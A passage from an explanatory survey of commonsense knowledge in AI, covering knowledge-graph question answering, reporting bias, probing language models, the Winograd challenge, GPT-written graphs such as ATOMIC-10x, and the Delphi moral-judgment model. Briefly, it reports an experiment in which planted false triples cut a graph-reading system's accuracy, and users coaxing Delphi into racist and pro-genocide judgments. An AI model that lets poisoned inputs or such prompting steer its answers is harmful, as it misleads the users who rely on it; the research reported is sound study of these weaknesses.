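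The learned scrambling is a special case because the program searched for a nonsensical graph that would keep the system accurate. A typical scrambled graph would not work as well on CommonsenseQA. But the result shows that high accuracy with a graph does not prove that a system uses the relations in their ordinary sense. Correcting a false triple in ConceptNet would not necessarily improve MHGRN's answers, and on OpenBookQA it would probably change nothing.

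### Explanations that people could not use

Raman and colleagues then asked three people to rate the paths that MHGRN offers as explanations. The raters saw the top-scoring path for each answer option, taken from questions that MHGRN had answered correctly. They scored each path from 0 to 1 on readability (whether it made sense) and usability (whether it was relevant to the question and the option).

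| | Readability, original | Readability, scrambled | Usability, original | Usability, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

In one of the better examples, James decides not to print his cards because he wants them to be more personal. In the original graph, the path ran from "print" through Antonym to "handwritten", a sensible reason for the answer. The scrambled graph replaced Antonym with NotDesires, so the path meant that printing does not desire handwriting. MHGRN answered correctly with both graphs.

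The ratings are weak evidence on their own. The sample was small, and the raters' agreement was only 0.19 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The paths for wrong options may also have lowered the usability scores, since wrong answers often have no good justification. Still, the raters found even the original paths mostly unhelpful, and on CommonsenseQA they found the scrambled ones no worse. Reading every triple that goes into such a system may not reveal why it chose its answer.

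### Counting links

To find out what the graph networks were doing, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) retrained KagNet, MHGRN and QA-GNN in *GNN is a Counter?* with a method that removes unneeded weights. The method removed almost all of the weights that process the initial embeddings representing the concepts' meanings, but accuracy did not fall.

The researchers then built a much simpler replacement. It counts the links of each type and notes whether a link joins concepts from the question, the answer option or elsewhere. A small network turns the counts into a score, which the program adds to the language model's score. With RoBERTa-Large, this counter scored 74.1% on CommonsenseQA, compared with 73.4% for QA-GNN on the same questions. A version that learns how much each type of link should count scored 74.5%. Its graph component has about 3,000 adjustable weights, compared with 2.8 million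 in QA-GNN's.

As a simplified example, suppose the program has learned to give 0.9 points for an AtLocation link between the question and an option, and 0.2 for a RelatedTo link. An option with one link of each type gets 1.1 points, whether the linked concepts are "child" and "schoolroom" or "fish" and "bicycle". The program adds up evidence that the option is connected to the question, and only the language model processes the words.

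Because a program that only counts links gets similar scores to the larger systems, their scores are no evidence of more complicated reasoning. The larger systems may still do more than count, since two programs can get similar scores in different ways. Counting also suits CommonsenseQA, because a worker invented one of the answer options for each question, and the number and type of links can help identify it.

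An advantage of the counter is that a user can print the value of each link and see exactly how the graph's part of the score was calculated. The rest of the score comes from the language model and can't be broken down this way.

### Noisy triples and newer models

Errors in ConceptNet explain some of the results. Raman and colleagues found wrong relations in the graph that the scrambling sometimes corrected by chance. They suggested that their results could also be good news, because a system that can use a small amount of correct information doesn't need a perfectly clean graph. That is plausible for CommonsenseQA, but it can't explain why MHGRN did so well on OpenBookQA with only ten links left.

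A more serious limitation is that the systems are old. Raman and colleagues used BERT-Base, which has about 110 million weights, tiny by current standards. Current models usually receive triples as text in the prompt, as KEAR did, and can follow instructions about how to use them.

Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, tested six such models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model answered 125 factual questions with the help of triples from Wikidata, normally 50 per question. These included the triples that lead to the answer, which Canedo calls the answer path, and facts about related things. Answers were scored by F1, which measures how closely their words match those of the official answer. If the official answer is "George W. Bush", the answer "George Bush" gets an F1 of 0.8 because both of its words are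 correct but one of the three required words is missing.

| Triples in the prompt | Model may also use its own knowledge | Model must use only the triples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct ones | 0.627 | 0.579 |
| None | 0.299 | 0.035 |
| Ones from an unrelated question | 0.231 | 0.005 |

The two columns can't be compared directly because the instructions also asked for different answer formats. Within each column, the correct triples made a large difference. Replacing about half of the triples in the prompt with unrelated ones changed the score by only 0.003, as long as the answer path remained. These models' answers therefore depended on the particular facts a person would look for. Raman and colleagues could not show this for MHGRN.

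When the models could use their own knowledge, they did not depend entirely on the triples they were given. They still scored 0.231 with unrelated triples, so some correct answers must have come from their weights.

Canedo's questions were also easier to check than commonsense questions. A triple can record who succeeded a president, but the path from "child" to "schoolroom" only makes one option more likely than the others. Common sense is also so widely shared that a model's weights will usually contain the relevant fact already. An equivalent test for common sense would have to supply false everyday facts and measure whether the answers changed.

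Canedo cites an experiment on factual questions in which Zhao and colleagues planted false triples, cutting the F1 score of RoG, another system that reads knowledge graphs, from 70% to 38%. Canedo warns that models don't detect when the triples they receive are wrong, so anyone who can edit the knowledge base can influence the models' answers.

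## Language models as the source of commonsense knowledge

Language models now learn most everyday knowledge from ordinary text, without anyone entering it by hand. In the early 2010s, there was a good argument that this could not work. People rarely write down what everyone already knows, so a program that learns from text should get a distorted picture of the world.

### Reporting bias

In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme measured this distortion, which they called reporting bias, by counting phrases in about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared nearly four times as often as "breathed", and the text described people as late 15 times as often as on time. It mentioned people's eyes almost 400 times as often as their spleens, although nearly everyone has both.

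By their figures, the United States had about 4.3 million car crashes and 83 plane crashes in 2006. The text contains 0.4 mentions for each car crash and about 7,300 for each plane crash. The comparison is rough because the text also covers other countries and years, but that can't explain an 18,000-fold difference.

Gordon and Van Durme gave two reasons for the bias. Writers leave out what readers can work out for themselves, and they choose subjects that interest people. People hardly ever state very basic facts, such as that an object can't be in two places at once. Knowledge bases written by hand can have the same problem. According to Lenat, Cyc once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because everyone in its records from that period was famous.

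The bias was a serious problem for programs that extracted statements from text and treated repetition as evidence. One of them, KNEXT, produced 73 million different statements. In an evaluation, judges preferred statements it had found at least twice to those it had found only once, but further repetition made no difference.

Gordon and Van Durme also pointed out that text contains indirect evidence of what people take for granted. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. Vanderwende had made a similar point about "but luckily". An extraction program needs a separate rule for each such clue, while a language model trains on all of them at once, because information about glass helps it predict the words that follow "I dropped the glass, but".

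### Filling in the blanks

In 2019, as language models were replacing the volunteers' collection, researchers began to test how much of this knowledge the models had absorbed. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, turned stored facts into sentences with a missing word. For ConceptNet triples, they went back to the original Open Mind sentences and hid one concept, so "Birds can fly" would become "Birds can ___". Each model then ranked about 21,000 possible words for the blank.

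BERT-Large did best of the models tested, on both commonsense and factual questions. In one test of factual questions, its top ten answers included the right one 57.1% of the time, compared with 63.5% for a knowledge base that a specially trained program had extracted from text. This measure is generous, since nine wrong answers could rank above the right one. Petroni and colleagues argued that the results were nevertheless a lower limit on how much knowledge the models contained, because rewording a question might have produced a right answer where the original wording did not.

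However, the models are also sensitive to wording, which is a disadvantage compared with a database, where an irrelevant word has no effect on a stored fact. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) describes two changes to the test. One adds "not" to the sentence. The other puts a misleading word in front, as in "Talk? Birds can ___", and uses only questions that BERT-Large had previously answered correctly. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review of this research, reports that such additions sharply reduced BERT's accuracy.

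Feldman, Davison and Rush (2019), in *Commonsense Knowledge Mining from Pretrained Models*, used BERT-Large to judge whether triples were true. Their program first turns a triple such as (ferret, AtLocation, pet store) into several possible sentences and picks the one that a second language model finds most natural. It then calculates

score = λ log P(*t* | *h*, *r*) − log P(*t* | *r*)

Here *h* is the first concept, *r* the relation and *t* the last concept. The first probability is BERT's estimate for "pet store" when "ferret" is visible, and the second is its estimate when "ferret" is hidden. λ sets the weight of the first probability.

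Suppose λ = 1 and including "ferret" raises the probability of "pet store" from 0.001 to 0.02. The score is log 20, or about 3. If "house" has a probability of 0.05 with or without "ferret", its score is 0. The subtraction removes the advantage of words that are common in any sentence of that type. The full method also calculates a score for predicting "ferret" from "pet store" and averages the two.

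The researchers compared this method with three programs trained on 100,000 ConceptNet triples. BERT scored 78.8 on F1, which combines precision and recall, at separating real ConceptNet triples from scrambled ones, while the three programs scored between 79.4 and 89.2. But earlier work had found that many of the test triples rephrased triples in the training data.

The order reversed on new triples taken from Wikipedia, where BERT did better than the programs trained on ConceptNet. Two people rated each program's 100 most confident choices from 0 to 4, and BERT's averaged 3.00, while the best trained program's averaged 2.61. The researchers had used these ratings to choose λ, which probably raised BERT's result a little. Some of BERT's choices were also true but not common sense, including a statement about vector bundles, a topic in advanced mathematics. Even so, the trained programs had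 evidently become better at recognising ConceptNet's entries than at recognising common sense.

### How much of the bias remains

Language models reduce reporting bias but do not remove it. *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) found that models were better than their training text at estimating how plausible common but unmentioned things are. The models also overestimated how plausible very rare things are, which made that part of the bias worse.

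Colour is a convenient test of reporting bias because people mention a blue pencil more readily than a yellow one. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) concluded that reporting bias inherently limits models trained only on text. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) found that training on images as well as text helped, while making the models larger did not. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, published later that year, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues tested PaLM and GPT-3, which were far larger than the models in most earlier studies. They concluded that very large models can overcome some types of reporting bias using text alone. The limit found in 2021 therefore seems to have been partly due to the small size of the models.

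Language models also have trouble with events that are possible but unusual. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) argues that reporting bias makes it harder for them to tell likely events from unlikely ones, because people write about the unlikely ones.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test designed to be very hard to pass without common sense. Each item is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large," "it" refers to the trophy, but changing "large" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. A program sees only one sentence of each pair and must decide what the pronoun refers to. If it ignores the changed word, for example by always choosing the last noun, it gives the same answer for both sentences and is right only half the time.

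The rules also excluded sentences solvable with simple word counts. A pair about a racing car and a school bus would not qualify because "racing car" and "fast" often occur together.

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) traces how programs improved on the challenge. At a contest in 2016, no program did much better than chance. In May 2019, a language model reached 72.5% on a standard set of 273 sentences, and in November another reached 90.1%. Researchers had further trained both models on similar problems.

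Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who co-wrote the paper and had helped to develop the challenge, did not accept the result as proof of common sense. They had assumed that a program able to solve such varied problems would also know a great deal more. Critics had warned them against this assumption. In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that engineers would find clever tricks for this one type of sentence. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, expected a smart graduate student to solve it, and Vid Kocijan, the paper's first author, was a graduate student when he built the system that scored 72.5%.

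Kocijan and colleagues are right that a narrow test can't establish common sense in general. It was also hard to check whether the test sentences followed the rules, because nobody had specified which collection of text to use when judging whether two words "often" occur together. But the result refutes the prediction that a program trained on text could not solve these problems.

### Scores and failures in 2025 and 2026

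*CommonWhy* (Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner, 2026) describes language models as nearly perfect on existing tests about general concepts, such as CommonsenseQA. The paper therefore introduces a harder test, with 15,000 questions that combine common sense with facts about particular people, places and events. One question is why the German politician Katarina Barley would not need a visa to attend the 2024 Champions League final in London.

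The way they built it shows how roles had changed. GPT-5.1 wrote general rules about everyday life, such as who needs a visa, and two people checked them. The researchers did not trust the model with facts about individuals, so they took those from Wikidata. They then split the questions according to how much Wikidata records about the people and things in them:

| System | Correct, obscure subjects | Correct, well-known subjects |
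|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 67.9% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 57.1% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.8% | 46.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40.9% | 41.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.2% | 43.4% |
| GPT-5.1, answer checked against Wikidata | 56.2% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5.1, question translated into a Wikidata query | 18.5% | 20.5% |

The two halves of the test use the same commonsense rules, so the difference between the columns comes from the facts. That difference is at most about six points and usually smaller. Even answers marked correct often contained invented facts.

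The scores probably understate the models' ability. GPT-4o marked an answer correct if it matched one of the listed reasons, and the lists included only reasons that both human annotators had found. A model that gave another valid reason would lose the point. All five models are also older than the leading models of late 2026.

Models can also struggle to state the common sense a problem needs. In *Commonsense on Demand*, Jayaweera, Yanqui and Dorr (2025) gave two open models pairs of sentences, such as one about a woman with a big grin and one saying that she has been shot. Each model had to write a general fact connecting the two, for example that people who have been shot usually show distress. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as the judge, accepted 64% of the statements from gpt-oss-120b and 44% of those from Llama-3.1-70B on the easier of two tests. On the harder test, it accepted 57% and 38%.

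Jayaweera and colleagues present these figures as factual accuracy, but the judge rated how *helpful* each statement was, and anything below 9 out of 10 counted as wrong. Many of the rejected statements may have been true. On the easier test, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy rose from 76.8% to 85.3% when it received its own statements only where the judge had rated them highly. But the judge had seen the correct answers, so a real system could not choose its statements this way. When Llama received its own statements every time, whatever their rating, its accuracy fell from 69.5% to 65.9%.

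### ATOMIC-10x: a graph written by GPT-3

Once models had this knowledge, researchers could ask them to write it down. *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* describes how GPT-3 wrote most of ATOMIC-10x, a graph in the format of ATOMIC 2020:

1. The researchers chose 100 well-written events from ATOMIC 2020. They showed GPT-3 ten of these at a time, as a numbered list, and let it continue the list. This produced 165,000 different events.
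2. They wrote a prompt for each of seven relations, with ten examples. For what an event requires, one example says that before X goes jogging, X needs to put on running shoes.
3. A smaller and cheaper version of GPT-3 gave ten answers for each event and relation. After removing duplicates and fragments, the team had 6.46 million triples.
4. Paid workers judged 10,000 of the triples, with one judgment each.
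5. The team used 8,000 of these judgments to train a critic, a smaller language model that predicts whether a person would accept a triple. It then discarded the triples with the lowest scores.

The critic removed two main types of mistake. Some events made no sense, such as having a fire in the bath. In other triples the event and the answer were each reasonable but did not fit together, as when X can't find his shirt and is therefore wearing a shirt.

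ATOMIC 2020 has about 609,000 triples for the same seven relations. The researchers estimated its cost at $40,000, or about $0.06 a triple, compared with $6,000 for ATOMIC-10x, or about $0.001 a triple. *NovaCOMET* gives a lower figure of three cents for a human-written triple, which still makes GPT-3 about 30 times cheaper, not counting the cost of training it.

Workers rated samples from both graphs by majority vote. Multiplying size by acceptance gives the last column:

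| Graph | Triples | Accepted | Acceptable triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC 2020 (seven relations) | 0.6 million | 86.8% | 0.5 million |
| ATOMIC-10x, unfiltered | 6.5 million | 78.5% | 5.1 million |
| Lightly filtered | 5.1 million | 88.4% | 4.5 million |
| More filtered | 4.4 million | 91.5% | 4.0 million |
| Heavily filtered | 3.0 million | 95.3% | 2.9 million |
| Most filtered | 2.5 million | 96.4% | 2.4 million |

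Light filtering is enough to match the accuracy of the human-written graph. The most strictly filtered version is much more accurate, but the critic removed about 2.7 million acceptable triples along with 1.3 million bad ones.

Workers can also accept a high share of a model's answers when those answers are repetitive. ATOMIC-10x has over a million answers about how X feels, but they use only about 2,000 different phrases, with an average length of less than two words. The human-written graph has 62,424 such answers and about 12,000 different phrases. Workers will seldom reject "happy" as a reaction to good news, but it gives a program very little information. The model's answers about obstacles were more varied, with about 874,000 different ones out of a million.

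### Is the larger graph better for training?

The researchers first tested their graph by training new versions of COMET on it. The version trained on the most strictly filtered part of the graph gave acceptable answers 87.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for the same design trained on ATOMIC 2020 and 73.3% for GPT-3. COMET had already beaten GPT-3 in 2020 with human-written triples, but this time GPT-3 had written the training data. The researchers suggested that filtering and a narrower subject might explain why COMET did better than GPT-3.

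A later test on other tasks was less favourable. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *CAR*, compared models that had turned either graph into multiple-choice practice questions. The models then took five commonsense tests without training on any of those tests' own questions:

| System | Average of five tests | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 20.0% |
| RoBERTa-Large, no graph | 56.6% | 45.0% |
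| RoBERTa-Large, ATOMIC-10x | 63.8% | 59.4% |
| RoBERTa-Large, ATOMIC | 65.9% | 64.2% |
| DeBERTa-v3-Large, no graph | 45.6% | 25.4% |
| DeBERTa-v3-Large, ATOMIC-10x | 71.4% | 71.6% |
| DeBERTa-v3-Large, ATOMIC | 71.8% | 67.0% |
| ChatGPT, no graph | 70.2% | 74.5% |
| People | 91.2% | 88.9% |

Training only on ATOMIC-10x did not beat training on the original ATOMIC on average, even though ATOMIC-10x is the larger graph. With DeBERTa the two performed almost equally, and ATOMIC-10x did better on CommonsenseQA.

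The study suggests that GPT-3's vague answers are the cause. The practice questions take their wrong options from other triples, and an answer like "happy" suits so many events that it will often be correct even when the question counts it as wrong. The study's own check does not support this explanation, although the repetition in ATOMIC-10x makes it plausible. Experts found an acceptable "wrong" option in 42.7% of a sample of questions made with ATOMIC-10x, and in 45.7% of those made from ATOMIC alone.

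### A cultural graph from GPT-4o

Researchers have since extracted more specialised graphs from newer models. In *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026) prompted GPT-4o about daily life in five countries, covering 65 topics such as breakfast, weddings and traditional games. The model first generated statements of the form "if someone does this, then that follows". It then extended these into chains of events by adding steps between the two actions and after the second. The team did this in English and in each country's own language, and kept about 54,000 statements.

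Two native speakers per country judged whether the statements were correct and whether the chains were logical and free of contradictions, which is a limited test of consistency:

| Country | Correct, English | Correct, own language | Coherent chains, English | Coherent chains, own language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 96.6% | – | 82.9% | – |
| Egypt | 89.2% | 82.8% | 96.1% | 89.9% |
| Japan | 88.3% | 83.4% | 42.9% | 63.9% |
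| China | 86.9% | 85.2% | 70.2% | 59.9% |
| Indonesia | 81.0% | 70.7% | 72.2% | 73.9% |

GPT-4o was more accurate in English for every country. Its English chains were more coherent only for Egypt and China, though Tonga and colleagues describe them as more coherent in general. Across the four countries with two languages, coherence averaged about 70% in English and 72% in the local language. Each country had two judges, so small differences mean little.

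Many correct statements were not specific to the country. The judges considered 13.4% of the Arabic statements about Egypt culturally specific, compared with 56.9% of the English ones. Smaller models given the statements or chains scored about one point higher on average on questions about Indonesian culture. On questions about Arab culture, the change ranged from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 0.4.

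### Why language models took over

Low cost is the most obvious explanation for the shift from crowdsourcing to language models, and the figures for ATOMIC-10x support it, but cost became decisive only when the output was also good enough to use. TransOMCS had already provided cheap knowledge, and judges rejected most of it.

There is also good evidence that language models cover more commonsense knowledge than the knowledge bases do, although nobody has measured this directly. ConceptNet and ATOMIC barely overlap, which suggests that each misses most of what a program might need. BERT did better than programs trained on ConceptNet on triples from a new source. A model can also respond to an event that no crowdworker described, though its response may be vague.

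The Winograd sentences are a good test of sensitivity to context. A program that looks up "trophy" and "suitcase" in a graph gets the same triples for both versions of the sentence, so it needs another way to use the word "large" or "small". A program that ignores that word cannot score 90%. Tests that put misleading words in front of BERT's questions showed that the early models were also sensitive to context that should not have mattered.

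Language models also don't have to match a question to the right entries in a knowledge base, which systems such as KagNet do crudely as a first step. In *CommonWhy*, GPT-5.1 got 57% to 60% of the questions right by itself, but only about 20% when it had to translate them into formal queries. The difficulty of matching explains only part of this gap, because Wikidata contains the facts behind the answers but not the commonsense rules that connect them.

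The most important reason is probably that language models could use text people had already written. BERT was trained on 3.3 billion words, while Open Mind Common Sense collected about a million English sentences, or perhaps 10 million words. The low cost and broad coverage of language models both depend on this much larger supply of text. Da and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this, since T5 needed only 69 triples to produce mostly acceptable answers.

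KNEXT and TransOMCS also used large amounts of text, but they had to turn each sentence into a separate statement and then select which statements to accept. A language model combines weak evidence from many sentences in the same weights, including sentences that only hint at what their writers took for granted. Learned representations worked better because they could use this evidence without first turning it into statements.

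Models trained on human-written knowledge graphs remained competitive for a while. In 2023 DeBERTa, with fewer than half a billion weights, slightly outscored ChatGPT on average on commonsense questions after training on ATOMIC. But someone had to prepare the graph and train DeBERTa for this type of question, while ChatGPT could answer without either step.

### A crowd that nobody asked

Language models are crowdsourced in the sense that their knowledge comes from text written by many people. BERT, for example, was trained on English Wikipedia, which volunteers write, and a collection of books. Unlike contributors to commonsense knowledge bases, these people were writing for other readers. Nobody asked them what everyone knows, and they could not vote on what the model learned. A model's knowledge also depends on who writes and in which language, which may be why GPT-4o was less accurate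 about Indonesia than about England.

This change made sources much harder to trace. A ConceptNet triple comes with a record of its source. Because GPT-3 produced every answer in ATOMIC-10x, readers can't see which texts led the model to write a triple, though they can still judge whether it is reasonable.

Answers also became less stable. A database returns the same entry each time, while a language model's answer can change with the wording of the question or from one run to the next. For this reason, Jayaweera and colleagues had each model write its statements five times and averaged the results.

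Extracting a graph from a language model makes the knowledge readable again, but editing the graph does not correct the model. If someone deletes the triple about the missing shirt from ATOMIC-10x, GPT-3 can still produce it, because the graph is only a copy of some of the model's output.

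## Delphi: crowdsourced moral judgments in a trained model

Delphi is a language model that predicts how people would judge everyday actions, such as ignoring a phone call or driving a friend to the airport. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, where researchers had built ATOMIC, released it in 2021. They trained it on crowd workers' written moral judgments, much as the COMET team had trained a model on crowd-written triples.

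### Rules of thumb about conduct

Most of the judgments come from *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020), a collection based on 104,000 one-line situations from two Reddit forums, an advice column and a set of short stories. Workers read a situation and wrote one to five rules of thumb for it, 292,000 in all. Each rule combines an action with a judgment, as in "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". The researchers asked workers for the sort of thing one would tell a five-year-old about good behaviour.

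One situation can lead to rules that favour different people. The rules for "Punching a friend who stole from me" are that injuring people is unacceptable, people should not steal, betraying a friend is bad and wanting revenge is OK.

Workers also labelled the rules with 12 attributes, including whether the action is legal and what share of people would probably agree with the rule. Workers who disagreed with a rule still had to record the judgment it expressed, but could choose a low share. These shares are guesses about other people, and the Pennsylvania survey found that such guesses can be far off on some subjects. Forbes and colleagues do not report how often the workers agreed with each other. They had 50 workers label each of 400 rules, and found that women and city dwellers tended to expect slightly more people to agree with the rules.

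Only 137 workers took part, of whom 89% were white and 94% had spent at least ten years in the United States. Forbes and colleagues describe the collection as covering English-speaking cultures in North America.

### From 292,000 rules to 1.7 million examples

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues combined Social Chemistry with four smaller collections to make the Commonsense Norm Bank, which has 1.67 million examples. About 87% come from Social Chemistry. That is roughly five for every rule, because software rewrote the rules in several forms. It turned actions into questions, added the original situation as context and reversed judgments. For example, it changed "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" to "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" and supplied the answer "no, it is kind". People therefore made far fewer than 1.67 million separate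 judgments.

The team started from Unicorn, a version of T5 further trained on commonsense questions. For each action, Delphi learned to produce a label and a short phrase such as "it's rude". The label is positive, negative or discretionary (up to the individual). Training took about three days.

A smaller T5 model reached 86.9% accuracy with 0.1% of the training data, about 1,400 examples, and 93.2% with all of it. Its weights probably already contained much of what it needed, as Da and colleagues had found for everyday events.

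### Accuracy against other models

| | Good, neutral or bad? | Bad or not? | Is this rule right? | Written answers that workers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 80.4% | 93.5% | 98.0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-3, 30 examples | 49.9% | 68.9% | 82.2% | 82.8% |
| GPT-3, no examples | 41.7% | 52.3% | 68.1% | – |
| Always the commonest label | 40.6% | 66.1% | 50.0% | – |

Jiang and colleagues compare Delphi's 92.8% with 60.2% for GPT-3 without examples, but the two figures measure different things. Delphi's figure is the share of written answers that a majority of three workers found plausible. GPT-3's figure matches the average of its scores in the two middle columns (52.3% and 68.1%). By that average, Delphi scores about 96%, and GPT-3 with 30 examples scores about 76%.

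About two thirds of Delphi's mistakes in the first column confuse "good" with "neutral", a boundary that is often arbitrary. For example, eating apples is good for you, but Delphi labels it discretionary, which is also reasonable.

The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), adds a score of 79.5% for GPT-4, which was given no examples. The researchers conclude that models need explicit moral teaching. However, like COMET when it was compared with GPT-3, Delphi had the advantage of training on examples in the style of the test, in this case 1.4 million.

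### Context and wording

Delphi's answers often changed sensibly with the context. It labeled mowing the lawn late at night rude, but okay "if you live in the middle of nowhere". On 259 situations the team wrote to test this ability, Delphi scored 88.7%, while GPT-3 scored 75.4% with three examples and 72.6% with thirty. The journal version reports a lead of 16.1 points, which is based on GPT-3's lower score; the lead over its higher score is 13.3 points.

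Changes that should not matter also affected the answers. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* reports that Delphi called becoming a robot "bad" and becoming a cyborg "acceptable". Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi judged spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children okay, and only $15 billion wasteful. Delphi also had trouble with illegal acts. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes Delphi's developers as saying that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light.

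### Biases

Visitors to the public website soon got Delphi to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocide judgments, according to Carnegie Council. The developers added a disclaimer within days, and later added three boxes that users had to tick before asking anything.

To measure bias, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 descriptions of people. This gave 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them. It rejected 6.1% of the statements that described people by wealth or class, and none of those that described people by gender or sexual orientation.

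When the statements read "should have the right", Delphi rejected only 0.2% of them. Some of the original errors may therefore reflect the fact that many people are denied their rights in practice. The remaining errors mostly concerned groups such as homeless people and people from North Korea.

The team then took 78,131 questions from the public website, had at least three workers check Delphi's answer to each, and trained an improved model called Delphi+. Delphi+ had error rates of 0.7% and 0.1%. Gaps in cultural knowledge are harder to count. For example, Delphi called eating with the left hand in India normal, although many people there consider it unclean.

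### A hybrid with explicit rules

Delphi-Hybrid adds written moral principles to the model's judgments. It handles a question in five steps:

1. GPT-3 rewords the event, and other software splits it into parts.
2. Delphi judges the original, the rewordings and the parts.
3. COMET generates likely causes and effects. Rules based on ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill", turn morally important words in this output into further judgments.
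4. The program builds a graph in which the points are judgments and the links mark conflicts between them.
5. It selects the most consistent set of judgments and takes a majority vote among them.

For the fifth step, the program makes this quantity as large as possible:

Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the program keeps judgment *i* and 0 if not, and wᵢ is the weight of that judgment. The second sum runs over pairs of conflicting judgments, and xᵢⱼ is 1 if the program keeps at most one of the pair and 0 if it keeps both.

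The journal version shows the graph for "mass genocide for greater good", which Delphi alone had judged neutral:

| What is judged | Source | Judgment | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original phrase | Delphi | Neutral | 3 |
| Two rewordings | Delphi | Negative | 3 each |
| "Mass genocide" | Delphi | Negative | 1 |
| "Achieve a greater good" | Delphi | Positive | 1 |
| Six applications of rules, including "do not kill" | Rules | Negative | 1 each |

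For simplicity, suppose each of the nine negative judgments conflicts with both the neutral and the positive one, making 18 conflicts. Keeping only the negative judgments gives 13 for their weights plus 18 for the resolved conflicts, or 31. Keeping only the other two gives 4 + 18 = 22, and keeping everything gives 17. The program therefore keeps the negative judgments and returns a negative verdict, as in the published result.

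The rules may not have been necessary here. If an editor deletes all six applications, six conflicts remain. The verdict is still negative, because the negative judgments then score 7 + 6 = 13, compared with 10 for the other two and 11 for keeping everything. In this simplified version, asking Delphi the same question in different words was enough to correct it.

The hybrid was 3.7 points more accurate than Delphi on hard questions from the public website but 2.0 points less accurate on the Norm Bank. Jiang and colleagues consider this tradeoff worthwhile because readers can trace a verdict to particular judgments and change the rules. But readers can't trace Delphi's own judgments any further, and those judgments count most toward the verdict in the example.

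### Does describing morality amount to prescribing it?

In *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), Zeerak Talat and colleagues argued that even a model that fitted the data well could only mimic the people who supplied it, and would lack the general sense of ethics that the name of an oracle suggests. Training on the Norm Bank supports a statement such as "these workers would probably call this wrong", but Delphi answers "it's wrong", which users can easily take as a verdict on what they should do.

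Such answers also hide minority opinions. Suppose 70 of 100 workers call an action okay and 30 call it wrong. Training rewards a model for matching these proportions, so a well-trained model would give "okay" a probability of 0.7. But a user who sees only the most likely answer, "it's okay", can't tell that 30 workers disagreed.

The minority view may also be missing from the data. *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022) reports that many Social Chemistry situations have few rules, and that these usually support only one side. The researchers had to write opposing rules themselves. Social Chemistry's workers had estimated how many people would agree with each rule, but Jiang and colleagues do not list those estimates among their training data. A disputed rule could therefore count as much as one that nearly everyone accepts.

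The developers replied that they were describing moral judgments, not prescribing them, and did not endorse the entries in the Norm Bank. They compared their approach to a 1951 proposal by the philosopher John Rawls to look for shared patterns in many people's judgments of particular cases. Rawls later added that general principles of justice should correct widely held prejudices, and the developers presented Delphi-Hybrid as a step in that direction. In the journal version, they cite Talat and colleagues among those who think it is hopeless to teach machines morality because people disagree so deeply. They reply that research in law, anthropology and psychology has found important similarities between moral systems. They also accept that models should reflect different values, and say that Delphi is not ready to guide people's decisions.

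The evidence of shared morality is a fair answer to the claim that there is no common morality to learn, but it doesn't remove the problem with presentation. The project also did more than describe people's moral judgments. The human rights test counted any rejection of a right as an error, whatever the workers believed. In another experiment, the team used Delphi's scores to choose which sentences a second model would add to a story. Both uses may be sensible, but they require someone to decide which judgments should prevail.

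### Constitutions written with the public

A later approach asks the public for general principles instead of judgments of particular cases. In Constitutional AI, a model helps to train itself by applying a written list of principles, called a constitution. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), members of the public proposed and voted on guidelines for how an AI should behave. The researchers selected guidelines based on the votes, grouped and rewrote them as principles, and trained a model with the resulting constitution.

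*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate a constitution more easily than the choices of crowd workers. It also says the public model performs at least as well as one trained on the constitution written by the AI company Anthropic. But the process is still a form of majority rule, since the model is governed by the principles that most participants chose. People in the minority can at least see which principle they lost to, whereas Delphi's answers don't reveal this.

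A readable principle may still have little effect on a model's behaviour. *C3AI* (2025), a paper on writing and evaluating constitutions, noted that nobody had investigated how closely a model trained on a constitution follows its specific principles.

| System | What people can read | What they cannot read |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | The examples it trained on | How it applies them to a new case |
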